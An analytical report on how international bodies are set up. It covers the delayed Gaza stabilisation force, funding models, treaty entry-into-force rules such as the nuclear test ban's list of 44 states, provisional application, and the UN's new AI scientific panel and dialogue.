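
#### Twenty thousand planned, none in Gaza by December

The Board said that the force would eventually have about 20,000 troops, and in December 2025 American officials expected the first deployment in early 2026. Indonesia, which had discussed sending thousands of soldiers, paused the talks in March 2026. By July the force was struggling to deploy even its first 10 to 20 soldiers, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. These soldiers were Moroccans who had been due in June, and they would first guard a logistics base on the Israeli side of the border.

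The money was also slow to arrive. Governments had pledged about $17 billion for reconstruction, and an official of the Board said it had collected "hundreds of millions". Even $900 million would be about 5% of the pledges. The United Arab Emirates said it had already paid about $100 million.

By early December, Morocco, Kosovo and Albania had signed agreements to contribute troops. Kazakhstan, which an American official had expected to sign in July, had not. The Israeli cabinet approved a first deployment on 29 November. On 3 December the force's American commander, Major General Jasper Jeffers, announced that the force could receive up to 500 troops within 60 days, by 1 February 2027. They would go to Rafah, in a part of southern Gaza that the Israeli army controls.

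Preparations had advanced further than troop deployments. Jeffers had up to 50 American staff officers and more than 15 from five other countries, according to JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops*. The force had finished its logistics base and sent teams to train the first units in their home countries. But 500 soldiers would be 2.5% of the planned total, and if they arrive on the last possible day, more than half of the force's authorised term will already have passed.

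### Why the Gaza force was late

#### The task was unclear

The Security Council gave the force a broad mandate that included demilitarising Gaza, securing its borders, protecting aid and training a new police force. The Israeli government approved the first deployment solely to disarm Hamas. Jeffers described a more cautious plan in which the soldiers would start by securing roads and bases. The Straits Times' *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says* reports that he did not explain how or when they would disarm anyone. Xinhua's *Gaza stabilization force to deploy 500 troops in 60 days, commander says* (2026) reports that the scope of the force's authority was still unclear.

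A government considering sending a battalion to Gaza needs to know whether its soldiers will guard a road or fight Hamas, because a misunderstanding could get them killed. The IAEA's founders could leave "military purpose" undefined because, if the term was misread, a member might lose only a reactor project.

#### A regional war

Indonesia paused its talks during the war with Iran, citing regional instability. In the following weeks, clashes between Israel and Hezbollah killed four Indonesian peacekeepers in Lebanon. Daniel Shapiro, a former American defence official, thought the Iran war had also made other countries less willing to take part.

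The war is a good explanation for the loss of the largest potential contributor, but it doesn't explain why Israel and Hamas could not agree on the next step of the plan. Even without the war, that dispute would have kept many of Indonesia's soldiers out of Gaza.

#### Israel and Hamas both had to let the force work

By December Israel occupied about two thirds of Gaza, while Hamas controlled the area where most of the people lived. The force needed Israel's permission to enter Gaza, and to work in the area Hamas controlled, it would need to either get Hamas's cooperation or fight it.

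In its first report to the Security Council, in May, the Board of Peace (2026) called Hamas's refusal to disarm the main obstacle. By December, that refusal was at most half the explanation. The Straits Times reported that Hamas had accepted a Board plan to disarm while Israeli forces withdrew, and that Israel had rejected it. Israel ruled out any withdrawal before Hamas disarmed, and each side accused the other of breaking the ceasefire. Each wanted the other to act first, as the United States and the Soviet Union had over the Baruch Plan.

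Israel's permission was necessary for the first group. The cabinet had endorsed a deployment in July, but Prime Minister Netanyahu then put it on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Gaza gears up for 1st deployment of int’l force*. He approved the smaller pilot only after weeks of American pressure, and Jeffers announced the 500 places four days later. The short gap suggests that permission was the last obstacle to a small deployment. It is much weaker evidence of whether 20,000 soldiers would have come if Israel had agreed a year earlier.

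#### Money was short for other reasons

The $17 billion was for rebuilding Gaza, so its absence does not directly explain the shortage of soldiers. Until Hamas disarmed, reconstruction could take place only in areas under Israeli control, and few donors wanted to pay for projects there. Wealthy Arab states in particular thought such projects would entrench the occupation. The shortage of money therefore resulted largely from the dispute over disarmament and withdrawal.

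The Emirates paid partly because they saw that dispute differently. They have had normal relations with Israel since 2020, are critical of Hamas, and support a planned housing project for about 25,000 people in Rafah. Even that project had not started by July, and Hamas had stopped its surveyors at a checkpoint in May.

Of the four causes, the dispute between Israel and Hamas delayed the force most, and it also made the soldiers' task harder to define. The regional war then removed the contributor that could have sent the most people. More money alone would probably have changed little.

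### Assessed and voluntary contributions

In United Nations peacekeeping, governments choose whether to send soldiers, but all members owe a share of the cost. The United Nations pays countries that send troops a standard monthly amount for each soldier. The Board of Peace relies on voluntary contributions of both soldiers and money.

Voluntary money can arrive as soon as one government decides to pay. Assessed contributions take longer to set up because members must first agree on a scale that sets each member's share and approve a budget, and many national legislatures must then approve the payments. Founders who need to open within months may therefore have to start with donations. Once a scale exists, though, the body can bill members every year instead of repeatedly asking for donations.

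**Reliability.** An assessed contribution is a debt, so the body can plan around it and still claim late payments. But the body can't force a powerful member to pay. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union refused to pay for the United Nations forces in Egypt and the Congo, and France refused to pay for the Congo force. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that these costs were expenses of the organisation. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed enough that the Charter required it to lose its vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly held almost the whole session without formal votes to avoid enforcing this rule, and in 1965 the United States stopped insisting on enforcement.

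A voluntary pledge usually creates no such debt, so if a donor changes its mind, the body may have no legal claim to the money. This matters most for work that takes years, such as building a laboratory or keeping trained inspectors on staff.

**Influence of large payers.** A state that provides a quarter of the budget has influence whether contributions are assessed or voluntary, because everyone knows what would happen if it stopped paying. Withholding an assessed contribution breaks a rule, but a state can reduce a voluntary one the next year and can often choose which activities it funds.

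Suppose an agency needs $40 million for inspections, its main task, and $30 million each for research and training. Donors fully fund research and training but give only $20 million for inspections, so the agency has 80% of its total budget but only half of what it needs for inspections. If members had paid the same $80 million as general dues, the board could have funded inspections in full and cut research and training instead.

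Donors can fairly reply that they may give more when they can choose the purpose, and that a body that has to ask for money may spend it more carefully. A sensible compromise is to pay for the main task from assessed contributions and for extra services from donations. The IAEA roughly does this. Assessed contributions cover most of its inspection costs, while much of its technical help to developing countries depends on voluntary funds. Recipients have long complained that this help is less securely funded than inspections.

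### Telling a pledge from a usable resource

Announced totals are poor evidence that a body can start work. Four questions show whether a promise has become something it can use:

1. Has somebody with the authority to commit the resource signed an agreement?
2. Does the agreement name a unit or a sum of money?
3. Does it give a date for delivery?
4. What conditions remain, and who decides whether they have been met?

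An AI body would need expert inspectors and access to data centres, for example, instead of troops, but it could ask the same questions. The table applies those questions to the promises to the United Nations and to the Gaza force.

| Promise | Signed agreement | Unit or sum | Date | Remaining conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 43 forces, 1945 | Only the Charter's general promise | None | "As soon as possible" | A special agreement with the Council, then ratification |
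| Indonesian troops for Gaza, 2026 | None | Possibly thousands | None | Jakarta's judgement of regional stability |
| Gaza reconstruction pledges, July 2026 | None reported | About $17 billion in total | None reported | Disarmament, and where the money would go |
| Emirati payment, by July 2026 | No longer needed | About $100 million | Already paid | None reported |
| Troops from Morocco, Kosovo and Albania, December 2026 | Yes | Up to 500 places, not divided by country | By 1 February 2027 for the first group | Israeli cooperation and a clear task |

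Only the Emirati money was fully usable. The three troop agreements were much stronger than Indonesia's offer, but Jeffers had not said which countries would supply the first soldiers. His statement that the force could "receive" 500 troops described the base's capacity and did not commit any government to send them.

A pledge that depends on several conditions can be unreliable even if each one seems likely to be met, because a single failure is enough to block it, just as any one of five veto holders can stop a popular proposal. The conditions are also often linked. If a ceasefire collapses, a force can lose its host's permission and its contributors on the same day, so a planner should not count on one to make up for the other.

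The fourth question needs the most care, because a contributor that decides for itself whether its conditions have been met can refuse at any time without breaking its word. A condition such as "when the region is stable" leaves that decision to the contributor. Founders can make the pledge firmer by tying it to an event others can verify, such as the host's written permission, and by setting a date after which they will look for another contributor.

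## Bringing the treaty into force, and working before then

After founders settle the mandate, seats, votes and money, they must decide how many governments have to ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The body may open without the countries it needs if they require too few, or never open if they require too many. They must also decide how much a preparatory commission can do while ratifications come in.

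### Four rules and how long they took

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Ratifications needed | Further wait | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 26 October 1956 | 18, including 3 of 5 named states | None | 29 July 1957 | 9 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | Any 65 | 180 days, and at least two years from opening | 29 April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
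| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | 17 July 1998 | Any 60 | First day of the month after 60 days | 1 July 2002 | Just under 4 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | All 44 named states | 180 days, and at least two years from opening | Not in force | Over 30 years so far |

The clauses behind these numbers are only a few lines long and appear in the US State Department's *Article XXI Entry into Force* for the chemical weapons treaty, CJAD's *Entry into force* for the court, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) for the test ban.

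The IAEA Statute took effect fastest of the four treaties, although its named-state condition required three of five named powers to ratify it. Seventy countries signed the Statute on the first day, according to Hansard (1957). By 19 July 1957 at least 15 states had ratified it, but the Soviet Union was the only named power that had done so. The United Nations Treaty Series shows that the United States, Britain, Canada and France delivered their ratifications on 29 July, and the Statute took effect that day. The condition did little harm because two of the five could refuse without blocking the Statute.

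The International Criminal Court gained the ratifications it needed sooner than even its supporters expected. Diplomats had predicted that collecting 60 would take eight to ten years (Human Rights Watch, 2002). On 11 April 2002, ten states ratified together, bringing the total to 66 (Sadat, 2002, *The International Criminal Court Treaty Enters Into Force*). The United States, Russia and China were not among the 66, and this rule did not require them to ratify.

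### What each rule does to the odds

Suppose each of 44 named states has a 98% chance of ratifying and decides independently of the others. The chance that all of them ratify is

0.98⁴⁴ ≈ 0.41

If each state has a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 ratify is about 10%. Raising that to 90% would require each state to be about 99.8% likely to ratify, and few governments can be that sure of their own parliament.

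A rule that accepts any 65 states is far easier to meet. If 190 states could join and each has an even chance of ratifying, about 95 will ratify, and the chance that fewer than 65 do is less than 1 in 100,000. The treaty's chance of entering into force falls to about even only if each state's chance of ratifying is about a third. The IAEA's condition is also fairly easy to meet. If each of five named states is 80% likely to ratify, at least three will ratify 94% of the time, but all five will do so only 33% of the time.

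But states' decisions are linked, because they respond to the same wars, elections and quarrels, and this affects the two kinds of rule in opposite ways. Suppose relations among the great powers are good nine times in ten, and each of the 44 states is 99.9% likely to ratify when they are good and 81% likely when they are bad. Each state's overall chance of ratifying is still 98%, but the chance that all 44 ratify rises from 41% to 86%, because most refusals now happen together.

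The same clustering makes a treaty less likely to enter into force when it needs any 65 of 190 states to ratify. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and each state has a 70% chance of ratifying in good times and a 30% chance in bad times, so the average is still 50%. In bad times, only about 57 states would be expected to ratify, and the total would reach 65 only about 12% of the time. The treaty's overall chance drops from near certainty to about 56%.

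An average can also hide one reluctant state. If a treaty needs 44 states to ratify, and 43 are certain to do so while the last has a 12% chance, the average is 98% but the treaty has only a 12% chance of taking effect. A treaty that needs every listed state can't be more likely to take effect than its least willing state is to ratify, however the states' decisions are linked. Founders should therefore look for the most reluctant government on a list before they consider the list's length.

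States may also wait for each other to ratify. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, expects China to ratify the test ban if the United States does. Such links can make it more likely that every required state ratifies. If nine missing ratifications depended on four independent decisions, each with an even chance of success, all nine would arrive about 6% of the time, compared with 0.2% if the nine were independent with the same odds. But if two rivals each insist that the other go first, neither will ratify, even if both would be content with the treaty.

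### Why founders name states anyway

If certain states stay out of a treaty, it can be worthless or even leave its members worse off. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests by 1996, and the United States more than 1,000. If China had accepted a binding ban while the United States stayed out, China would have given up the chance to catch up while the United States could have extended its lead. A list of required states removes that risk because the treaty binds no one until every state on the list has ratified it.

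This argument is weaker when each member's participation is useful by itself. The International Criminal Court can try crimes committed on its members' territory, so it could do useful work with 60 members and no great powers. But a nuclear test ban would achieve very little if its members were 60 countries that had never planned to test.

Founders can protect themselves without giving every important state a veto. They can require ratification by some, but not all, of a list of named states, as the IAEA's founders did. They can also require a minimum number of ratifications from a group. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, for instance, needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's own members.

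A third option is to require ratification by countries that account for a set share of whatever the treaty regulates, but this can create a veto that nobody intended. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed ratifications from industrial countries that together produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for about 17%. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the industrial countries other than Russia accounted for only 47%. Russia could therefore decide whether the protocol took effect, and it ratified in late 2004, several months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

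Latin American governments found a more flexible solution in their 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region. The treaty was to take effect once every state in the region had ratified it and several outside conditions had been met, but any state could waive those requirements for itself. Once eleven states had done so, they could set up the treaty's agency, which they did in 1969. Brazil and Chile were more cautious and ratified without the waiver, so the original requirements still applied to them and they were not bound until 1994.

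### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size, for any purpose. It provides for a worldwide monitoring network and a 51-member Executive Council that can send inspectors. Sweden, Egypt and Brazil wanted the IAEA to do this work, but the United States and China objected, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). Negotiators therefore planned a new organisation in the same city as the IAEA.

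#### How 44 states got on the list

The Acronym Institute recorded that the five recognised nuclear powers met every week during 1996 to settle their differences, including over entry into force. They did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to start or resume it, and Britain, China and Russia were the firmest about this. The Indian magazine Frontline (1999) described the entry-into-force clause as a backroom device to bring in these "threshold" states, which could make nuclear weapons but had not declared any.

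The drafters chose the states using criteria that didn't single anyone out. A state is on the list if it belonged to the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, took part in that year's session, and appeared in the IAEA's published tables of power or research reactors. The date mattered because the Conference had admitted 23 members the day before, including Israel and North Korea. The criteria covered every state the nuclear powers were worried about, as well as Austria, Chile and Vietnam, which nobody feared would test.

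India announced on 20 June that it would not sign the treaty as it stood. Eight days later, the chairman's new text still required India's ratification for the treaty to enter into force. India then blocked the text in Geneva, and the treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly with that requirement unchanged.

The negotiators may have had no better choice. Patricia Lewis, who directed the UN's disarmament research institute until 2008, wrote in the foreword to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) that states accepted these provisions because they believed they could not otherwise agree on a treaty. If China or Russia would have rejected a text that could take effect without India, a looser rule would only have made the treaty fail earlier, during negotiation. But the negotiators could at least have given themselves a way to reconsider the rule, and they did not.

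The treaty lets the states that have ratified it hold regular conferences on how to bring it into force sooner. These conferences decide by consensus and can only encourage the remaining states to ratify. The treaty can't be amended until it is in force, so its members can't use the amendment procedure to shorten the list of states that must ratify first. They could write a separate agreement, as governments did for the seabed in 1994, but it would bind only the states that accepted it.

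#### The nine that are missing

In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty, which 188 states have signed (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*). The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specific states ratify it, and 35 of them have. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives the position of the other nine.

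| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 | Russia |

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against, when approval needed two thirds. Opponents doubted that small tests could be detected, or that American weapons would stay reliable without testing. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea has done so six times since 2006. Iran objected in 1996 to an annex that put Israel in the same regional group as Iran. The annex lists every state's region, which the IAEA's Statute does not, but the same dispute over regional groups arose anyway.

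Russia's parliament voted unanimously in October 2023 to withdraw its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The chairman of the lower house complained that the United States had failed to ratify it for 23 years. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) recounts that Russia wanted the same status as the United States, which had said during Donald Trump's first term that it would not seek ratification. The Biden administration formally changed that policy but never brought the treaty to a vote.

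Russia is still a signatory, so the Arms Control Association considers it bound not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The American position is harder to judge, because lawyers could disagree about whether one administration's statement ends that duty if the next administration reverses the statement.

The total number of ratifications is a misleading measure of progress. At the end of 2008 the treaty had 148 ratifications and lacked nine of the 44 it needs to enter into force. It has since gained 31 more but still lacks nine of the 44, because Indonesia ratified in 2012 and Russia later withdrew its ratification.

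A long wait gives states time to leave as well as to join. If each of 35 states has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of withdrawing its ratification, the chance that at least one has left after 20 years is about 50%. Under a treaty that accepts any 65 states, another state can replace one that withdraws, but a treaty that requires all 44 states on a list needs that same state to rejoin.

Few treaties with as much support as the CTBT have waited as long to enter into force. The Observer Research Foundation's *CTBT remains an elusive goal* incorrectly calls it the only multilateral treaty to have met such an uncertain fate, since the charter of a world trade organisation failed in 1950.

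#### What the commission has built

The signatories created a preparatory commission in November 1996, and it began building the monitoring network the next year. The full network will have 337 stations and laboratories, of which the commission had certified 307 (91%) by September 2025. Its instruments measure tremors in the ground, sound waves in the sea, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The facilities send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, which shares them with all the signatories.

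The network was only 60% complete when North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006, but 20 of its stations detected the small explosion. It has detected all five North Korean tests since. The network can now detect an explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, about a thirtieth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Its designers had aimed to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes. Governments also use the data for tsunami warnings.

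Russia has continued to help since it withdrew its ratification. It hosts 32 of the 337 facilities and finished the last of them in December 2023, a few weeks after the withdrawal. Robert Floyd, the head of the commission, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that Russia was still running the stations and sending their data to Vienna. The interview took place during a practice inspection in Namibia in 2026, which involved about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia.

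The commission charges signatories assessed contributions, so it doesn't depend on donations. But some governments pay late, and members have kept its budget at the same cash amount each year. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that the European Union said it was concerned about the freeze. If prices rise by 3% a year, a budget frozen for five years buys about 14% less by the end. A monitoring network needs repairs and new equipment whether or not its treaty is in force.

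#### What it cannot do

The commission can't send inspectors without an invitation, and it has no body that can rule on whether a state has broken the ban. An American accusation against China in February 2026 showed these limits in practice.

On 6 February the United States told the Conference on Disarmament that China had secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. It said China had hidden the blast by muffling its tremors, for example by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. Floyd replied that the network had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test. China called the accusation groundless.

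Eleven days later, after the United States had given an exact time, Floyd said the network had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart. They were far below the level at which the network can identify an explosion, so the data could not show their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research institute, examined the records separately and estimated that an ordinary underground explosion of this size would have equalled 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, while a muffled one could have been several hundred tonnes or more. It could neither confirm nor rule out a test, and said the event might have been a small earthquake.

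If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked for an inspection. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would have had to approve it, and the inspectors would have had to arrive within six days of the request. China could have spoken in the debate but not voted. An inspection in the summer of 2020 might have settled the question. By 2026 it would have been much less useful, because the radioactive gases that leak from an underground test decay within weeks or months.

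Countries have tested nuclear weapons far less often since 1996. Floyd counts fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945. The treaty can't be the only reason, because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped testing by the end of 1992. The restraint may be weakening. In October 2025 Trump ordered preparations to test "on an equal basis" with other countries. The ratifying states say that voluntary pauses are no substitute for a treaty in force.

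### The chemical weapons commission, 1993 to 1997

The preparatory commission for the Chemical Weapons Convention had similar work but a much easier rule for entry into force. It first met in The Hague in February 1993, a few weeks after the convention opened for signature. The commission planned for the treaty to take effect in January 1995, the earliest possible date. Ratifications were slower than planned, partly because governments had to pass laws on their chemical industries and partly because many were waiting for the United States and Russia, which had the two largest stockpiles.

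The commission used the extra time to write inspection procedures, choose equipment, draft staff and financial rules, and prepare the forms on which states would declare their chemicals. Hungary's ratification, the 65th, came on 31 October 1996 and started the 180-day countdown. The commission could then hire and train inspectors in time for a fixed date, so it didn't need to keep a large inspectorate waiting for years. The new organisation began inspections within weeks of opening.

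The commission's delegates still disagreed on some questions, such as how weak a mixture had to be before a company could leave it out of its declarations. They passed these questions to the new organisation, whose members agreed on limits for some chemicals in 2000 and for a group of more dangerous ones in 2009. The dispute over mixtures could wait because it affected only part of the inspectors' work. If the commission had insisted on a complete rulebook first, it might have delayed the inspection of weapons stockpiles by 12 years.

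#### How the deadline worked on Washington

When the countdown to the convention's entry into force began, neither the United States nor Russia, the two countries with most of the weapons, had ratified it. A list of required states is meant to prevent this. But the approaching start date also put pressure on them. A country outside the convention would have no vote at the first conference, no seat on the executive council and no inspectors on the staff, and its companies would face limits on trading certain chemicals with members. The American chemical industry lobbied for ratification.

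The US Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. The United States and China both delivered their ratifications the next day, four days before the convention took effect. Russia followed in November, shortly after Pakistan and Iran. The convention had 87 members on its first day, 22 more than it needed to take effect.

These penalties can't work in the same way for the test ban. Its treaty also reserves votes, council seats and professional posts for members, but the organisation can't open until all 44 listed states have joined, so none of them can be left outside a working organisation. This requirement protects the 44 from a treaty that leaves out their rivals, but it also means they don't face these penalties if they refuse to join.

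The test-ban treaty was harder to accept than the chemical weapons treaty. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons but had no such plan for its nuclear ones. An easier entry-into-force rule would probably have established the test-ban organisation by about 2000, but it might not have persuaded the Senate. Russia's delay also shows that a deadline doesn't get every government to act in time.

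### The trade organisation that never opened

After the Second World War, governments planned an International Trade Organization alongside the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Its charter covered tariffs, employment, foreign investment, cartels and commodity agreements. While governments were still drafting the charter, 23 countries negotiated tariff cuts in Geneva. They did not want to delay the cuts until the charter was finished, so on 30 October 1947 they signed a shorter text, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT).

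Provisional application let governments use GATT almost at once. In a separate protocol, eight governments, including the United States, Britain and France, agreed to apply it from 1 January 1948. Under the protocol's own named-state condition, all eight had to sign by 15 November 1947, and they did. The list was short, and each government had just won tariff cuts it wanted. They also had to follow many of GATT's rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, so they didn't need their legislatures to change those laws first.

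Governments finished the charter in Havana in March 1948, and 53 states signed the conference's final act. After the first year, the charter needed only 20 ratifications to enter into force. It didn't require any particular state to ratify, but nearly all the signatories waited to see what the United States would do. A US House committee held hearings in 1950 without bringing the charter to a vote, and that December the Truman administration announced that it would not ask Congress again. A low ratification threshold doesn't help if governments all think the body is pointless without a particular country.

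GATT reduced the pressure to rescue the charter. American exporters already had the tariff cuts, and the charter's remaining provisions were the ones business groups disliked, such as its weak protection for foreign investors. GATT was probably not the only reason the charter failed. Congress had become more sceptical, the Korean War had begun, and Britain was also unenthusiastic. But if the tariff cuts had depended on the charter, its supporters in Washington would have had more to offer.

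GATT served as the substitute until the World Trade Organization opened in 1995. For those 47 years it had no proper founding treaty as an organisation, and its staff came from the commission set up to prepare for the failed International Trade Organization. It still ran several rounds of negotiations that cut industrial tariffs deeply. Its system for settling disputes was weak because a country that lost a case could block the ruling. The charter's rules on cartels never took effect.

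### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Provisional application requires a clause in the treaty or a separate agreement among the states concerned. Under the general law of treaties, a state can normally end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join, but until then its obligations are binding. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to the former owners of the oil company Yukos under an energy treaty that Russia had signed and applied provisionally but never ratified. Cases like this make governments and parliaments more careful about agreeing to provisional application.

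Provisional application, in which a state follows a treaty before it takes effect, works best when the wait is short. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, the treaty would not bind it for another 30 days. Syria agreed to apply it immediately, and inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the treaty took effect for Syria.

Some supporters of the test ban have also considered provisional application, which would let the states that had ratified open the organisation and accept inspections among themselves. Johnson's book treats this as a last resort. The willing states are mostly the ones nobody suspects, and an inspection agreement among them would not have allowed anyone to visit the Chinese test site in 2020. It would also have shown the missing states that the others could manage without them. That might embarrass a government that wants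 a say in how the organisation is run, but it would relieve one that wants to avoid inspection.

### When interim work speeds a founding

Interim work helps most when it produces something that governments need before they can decide. The preparatory commission for the International Criminal Court drafted detailed definitions of the crimes and the rules for trials by mid-2000, when only a handful of states had ratified, so parliaments could see what they were accepting. The test-ban monitoring network similarly helps address one of the US Senate's objections from 1999, because the test-ban commission can now show years of results instead of a design.

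A realistic date for the treaty to take effect also helps. The IAEA's commission worked for about a year and the chemical weapons commission for just over four years, and each had to hand over to a permanent body. A commission without an end date faces other problems, such as replacing old equipment and persuading legislatures to pay every year for an organisation that doesn't formally exist.

Interim work removes the pressure to ratify when it gives reluctant states the main thing they wanted from the treaty. This is roughly what happened with GATT. The test-ban commission gives signatories its data, a voice in its decisions and the chance to have their citizens on its staff, whether or not they ratify. Ratifying would mostly commit them to accepting inspections and ending testing permanently. A government that is unsure about both has little to gain from ratifying.

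But the commission probably did not cause the test ban's failure to enter into force. India refused to sign before the commission existed, and the US Senate rejected the treaty when work on the monitoring network had barely begun. North Korea does not take part in the commission. The main obstacles are the nuclear programmes and rivalries of the nine states. Closing the commission to pressure them would have deprived the world of its best public evidence about nuclear tests, and would probably not have changed their minds.

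Founders can keep some pressure on states to ratify by reserving certain benefits for those that do, such as staff posts, contracts or a vote on the budget. They should be careful about withholding data, though. The test-ban network needs stations in countries that have not ratified, and Russia alone hosts nearly a tenth of the network's stations. If the commission stopped sharing data with those governments, they might stop sending data from their stations.

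A more useful precaution is to decide in advance what happens if the treaty is late coming into force. The founding text could allow the states that have ratified to meet after, say, five years and start the body by a two-thirds vote, with each state bound only if it agrees. Governments that fear being bound before their rivals could then stay out for longer, but they could no longer keep everyone else waiting for 30 years.

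## What governments have agreed on AI so far

Most international agreements on AI need no ratification, so they took effect quickly and require very little of governments. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious harm. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote. The United States proposed the first, adopted in March, on safe and trustworthy systems, and China proposed the second, adopted in July, on helping developing countries build their own expertise. That November, nine countries and the EU formed a network of their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, to compare methods.

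Governments have appointed a UN scientific panel, started a yearly UN dialogue, signed an agreement for a new organisation in Shanghai, and announced a channel between the United States and China for AI incidents. The Council of Europe has also opened a treaty for ratification. These arrangements can be compared by their mandate, membership, decision-making process, source of resources, and legal obligations.

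### The UN's panel and dialogue

On 22 September 2024, member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create both UN bodies, but left their terms for later. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes several months of negotiations in New York. The General Assembly adopted the terms on 26 August 2025, eleven months after the Compact.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel writes one report a year and can add shorter briefs. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe dangers but can't tell governments how to respond. The resolution doesn't give the panel the right to test models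 or see companies' records.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss seven subjects there, including safety, human rights, open-source models and the shortage of computing power in developing countries.

Neither the panel nor the dialogue may deal with military AI, and negotiators tightened that limit during the drafting. The third revised draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (United Nations, 2025), applied the exclusion to the resolution itself. The United Nations draft of 17 July 2025 extended it to everything the panel and the dialogue would do, and the Assembly kept that wording. Governments discuss AI weapons in separate UN talks. In November 2026, the Russian news site 72news reported that they had postponed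 the question of regulating these weapons until 2028.

The Assembly told the panel's forty members to elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing one. It gave them no voting rule and left them to decide how to settle disagreements. The dialogue takes no decisions. Its co-chairs choose the topics and write a summary, which no government has to approve. In 2027 they will also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, so the dialogue could lead to an agreed text for the first time that year.

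Both bodies use existing UN staff and money. The Assembly encouraged governments, companies and foundations to give more, provided they disclose their donations, but no member has to pay for either body. This makes the arrangement easier to agree on, but it leaves poorer countries unsure whether they can afford to take part.

The resolution doesn't bind any government to act on the panel's findings. Under its review clause, the Assembly "may" decide whether to continue both bodies during a review of the Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The clause doesn't specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision.

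#### Choosing the forty members

UN Secretary-General António Guterres received more than 2,600 candidates through an open call for the Scientific Panel on AI. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technology reviewed them, according to the Inquirer. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and all had to disclose their conflicts of interest. Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026. It included two Americans, the most the rules allowed, according to IISD's *UN Secretary General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

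The Assembly appointed all forty members on 12 February, 170 days after the resolution and almost 17 months after the Compact. One official had proposed the complete list, which avoided the delay the two climate funds faced when regional groups had to agree on a name for each seat.

The United States insisted on a recorded vote on appointing the UN's artificial intelligence panel. The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The other 72 member states did not take part. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian expert, who Ukraine said helped to run a leading state-owned bank.

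The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Inquirer also quotes her saying that "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. She complained that the selection had not been transparent.

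The United States had not demanded a vote on the resolution itself. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that it demanded one on an unrelated text about former Soviet states at the same meeting in August 2025, so it chose to let the AI resolution pass. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that less than a month after the resolution passed, a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The selection therefore can't be the whole reason for the later US objection.

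The objection did not stop the panel, which can summarise published research without the American government's help. Such an objection would matter more to a body that had to examine unpublished models, because American companies train many of the most capable ones.

#### The first sessions and the first brief

The dialogue opened with an informal meeting in New York in September 2025. The Assembly scheduled the first full session for Geneva in July 2026, alongside the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The resolution allowed that session to produce no more than a summary by the co-chairs.

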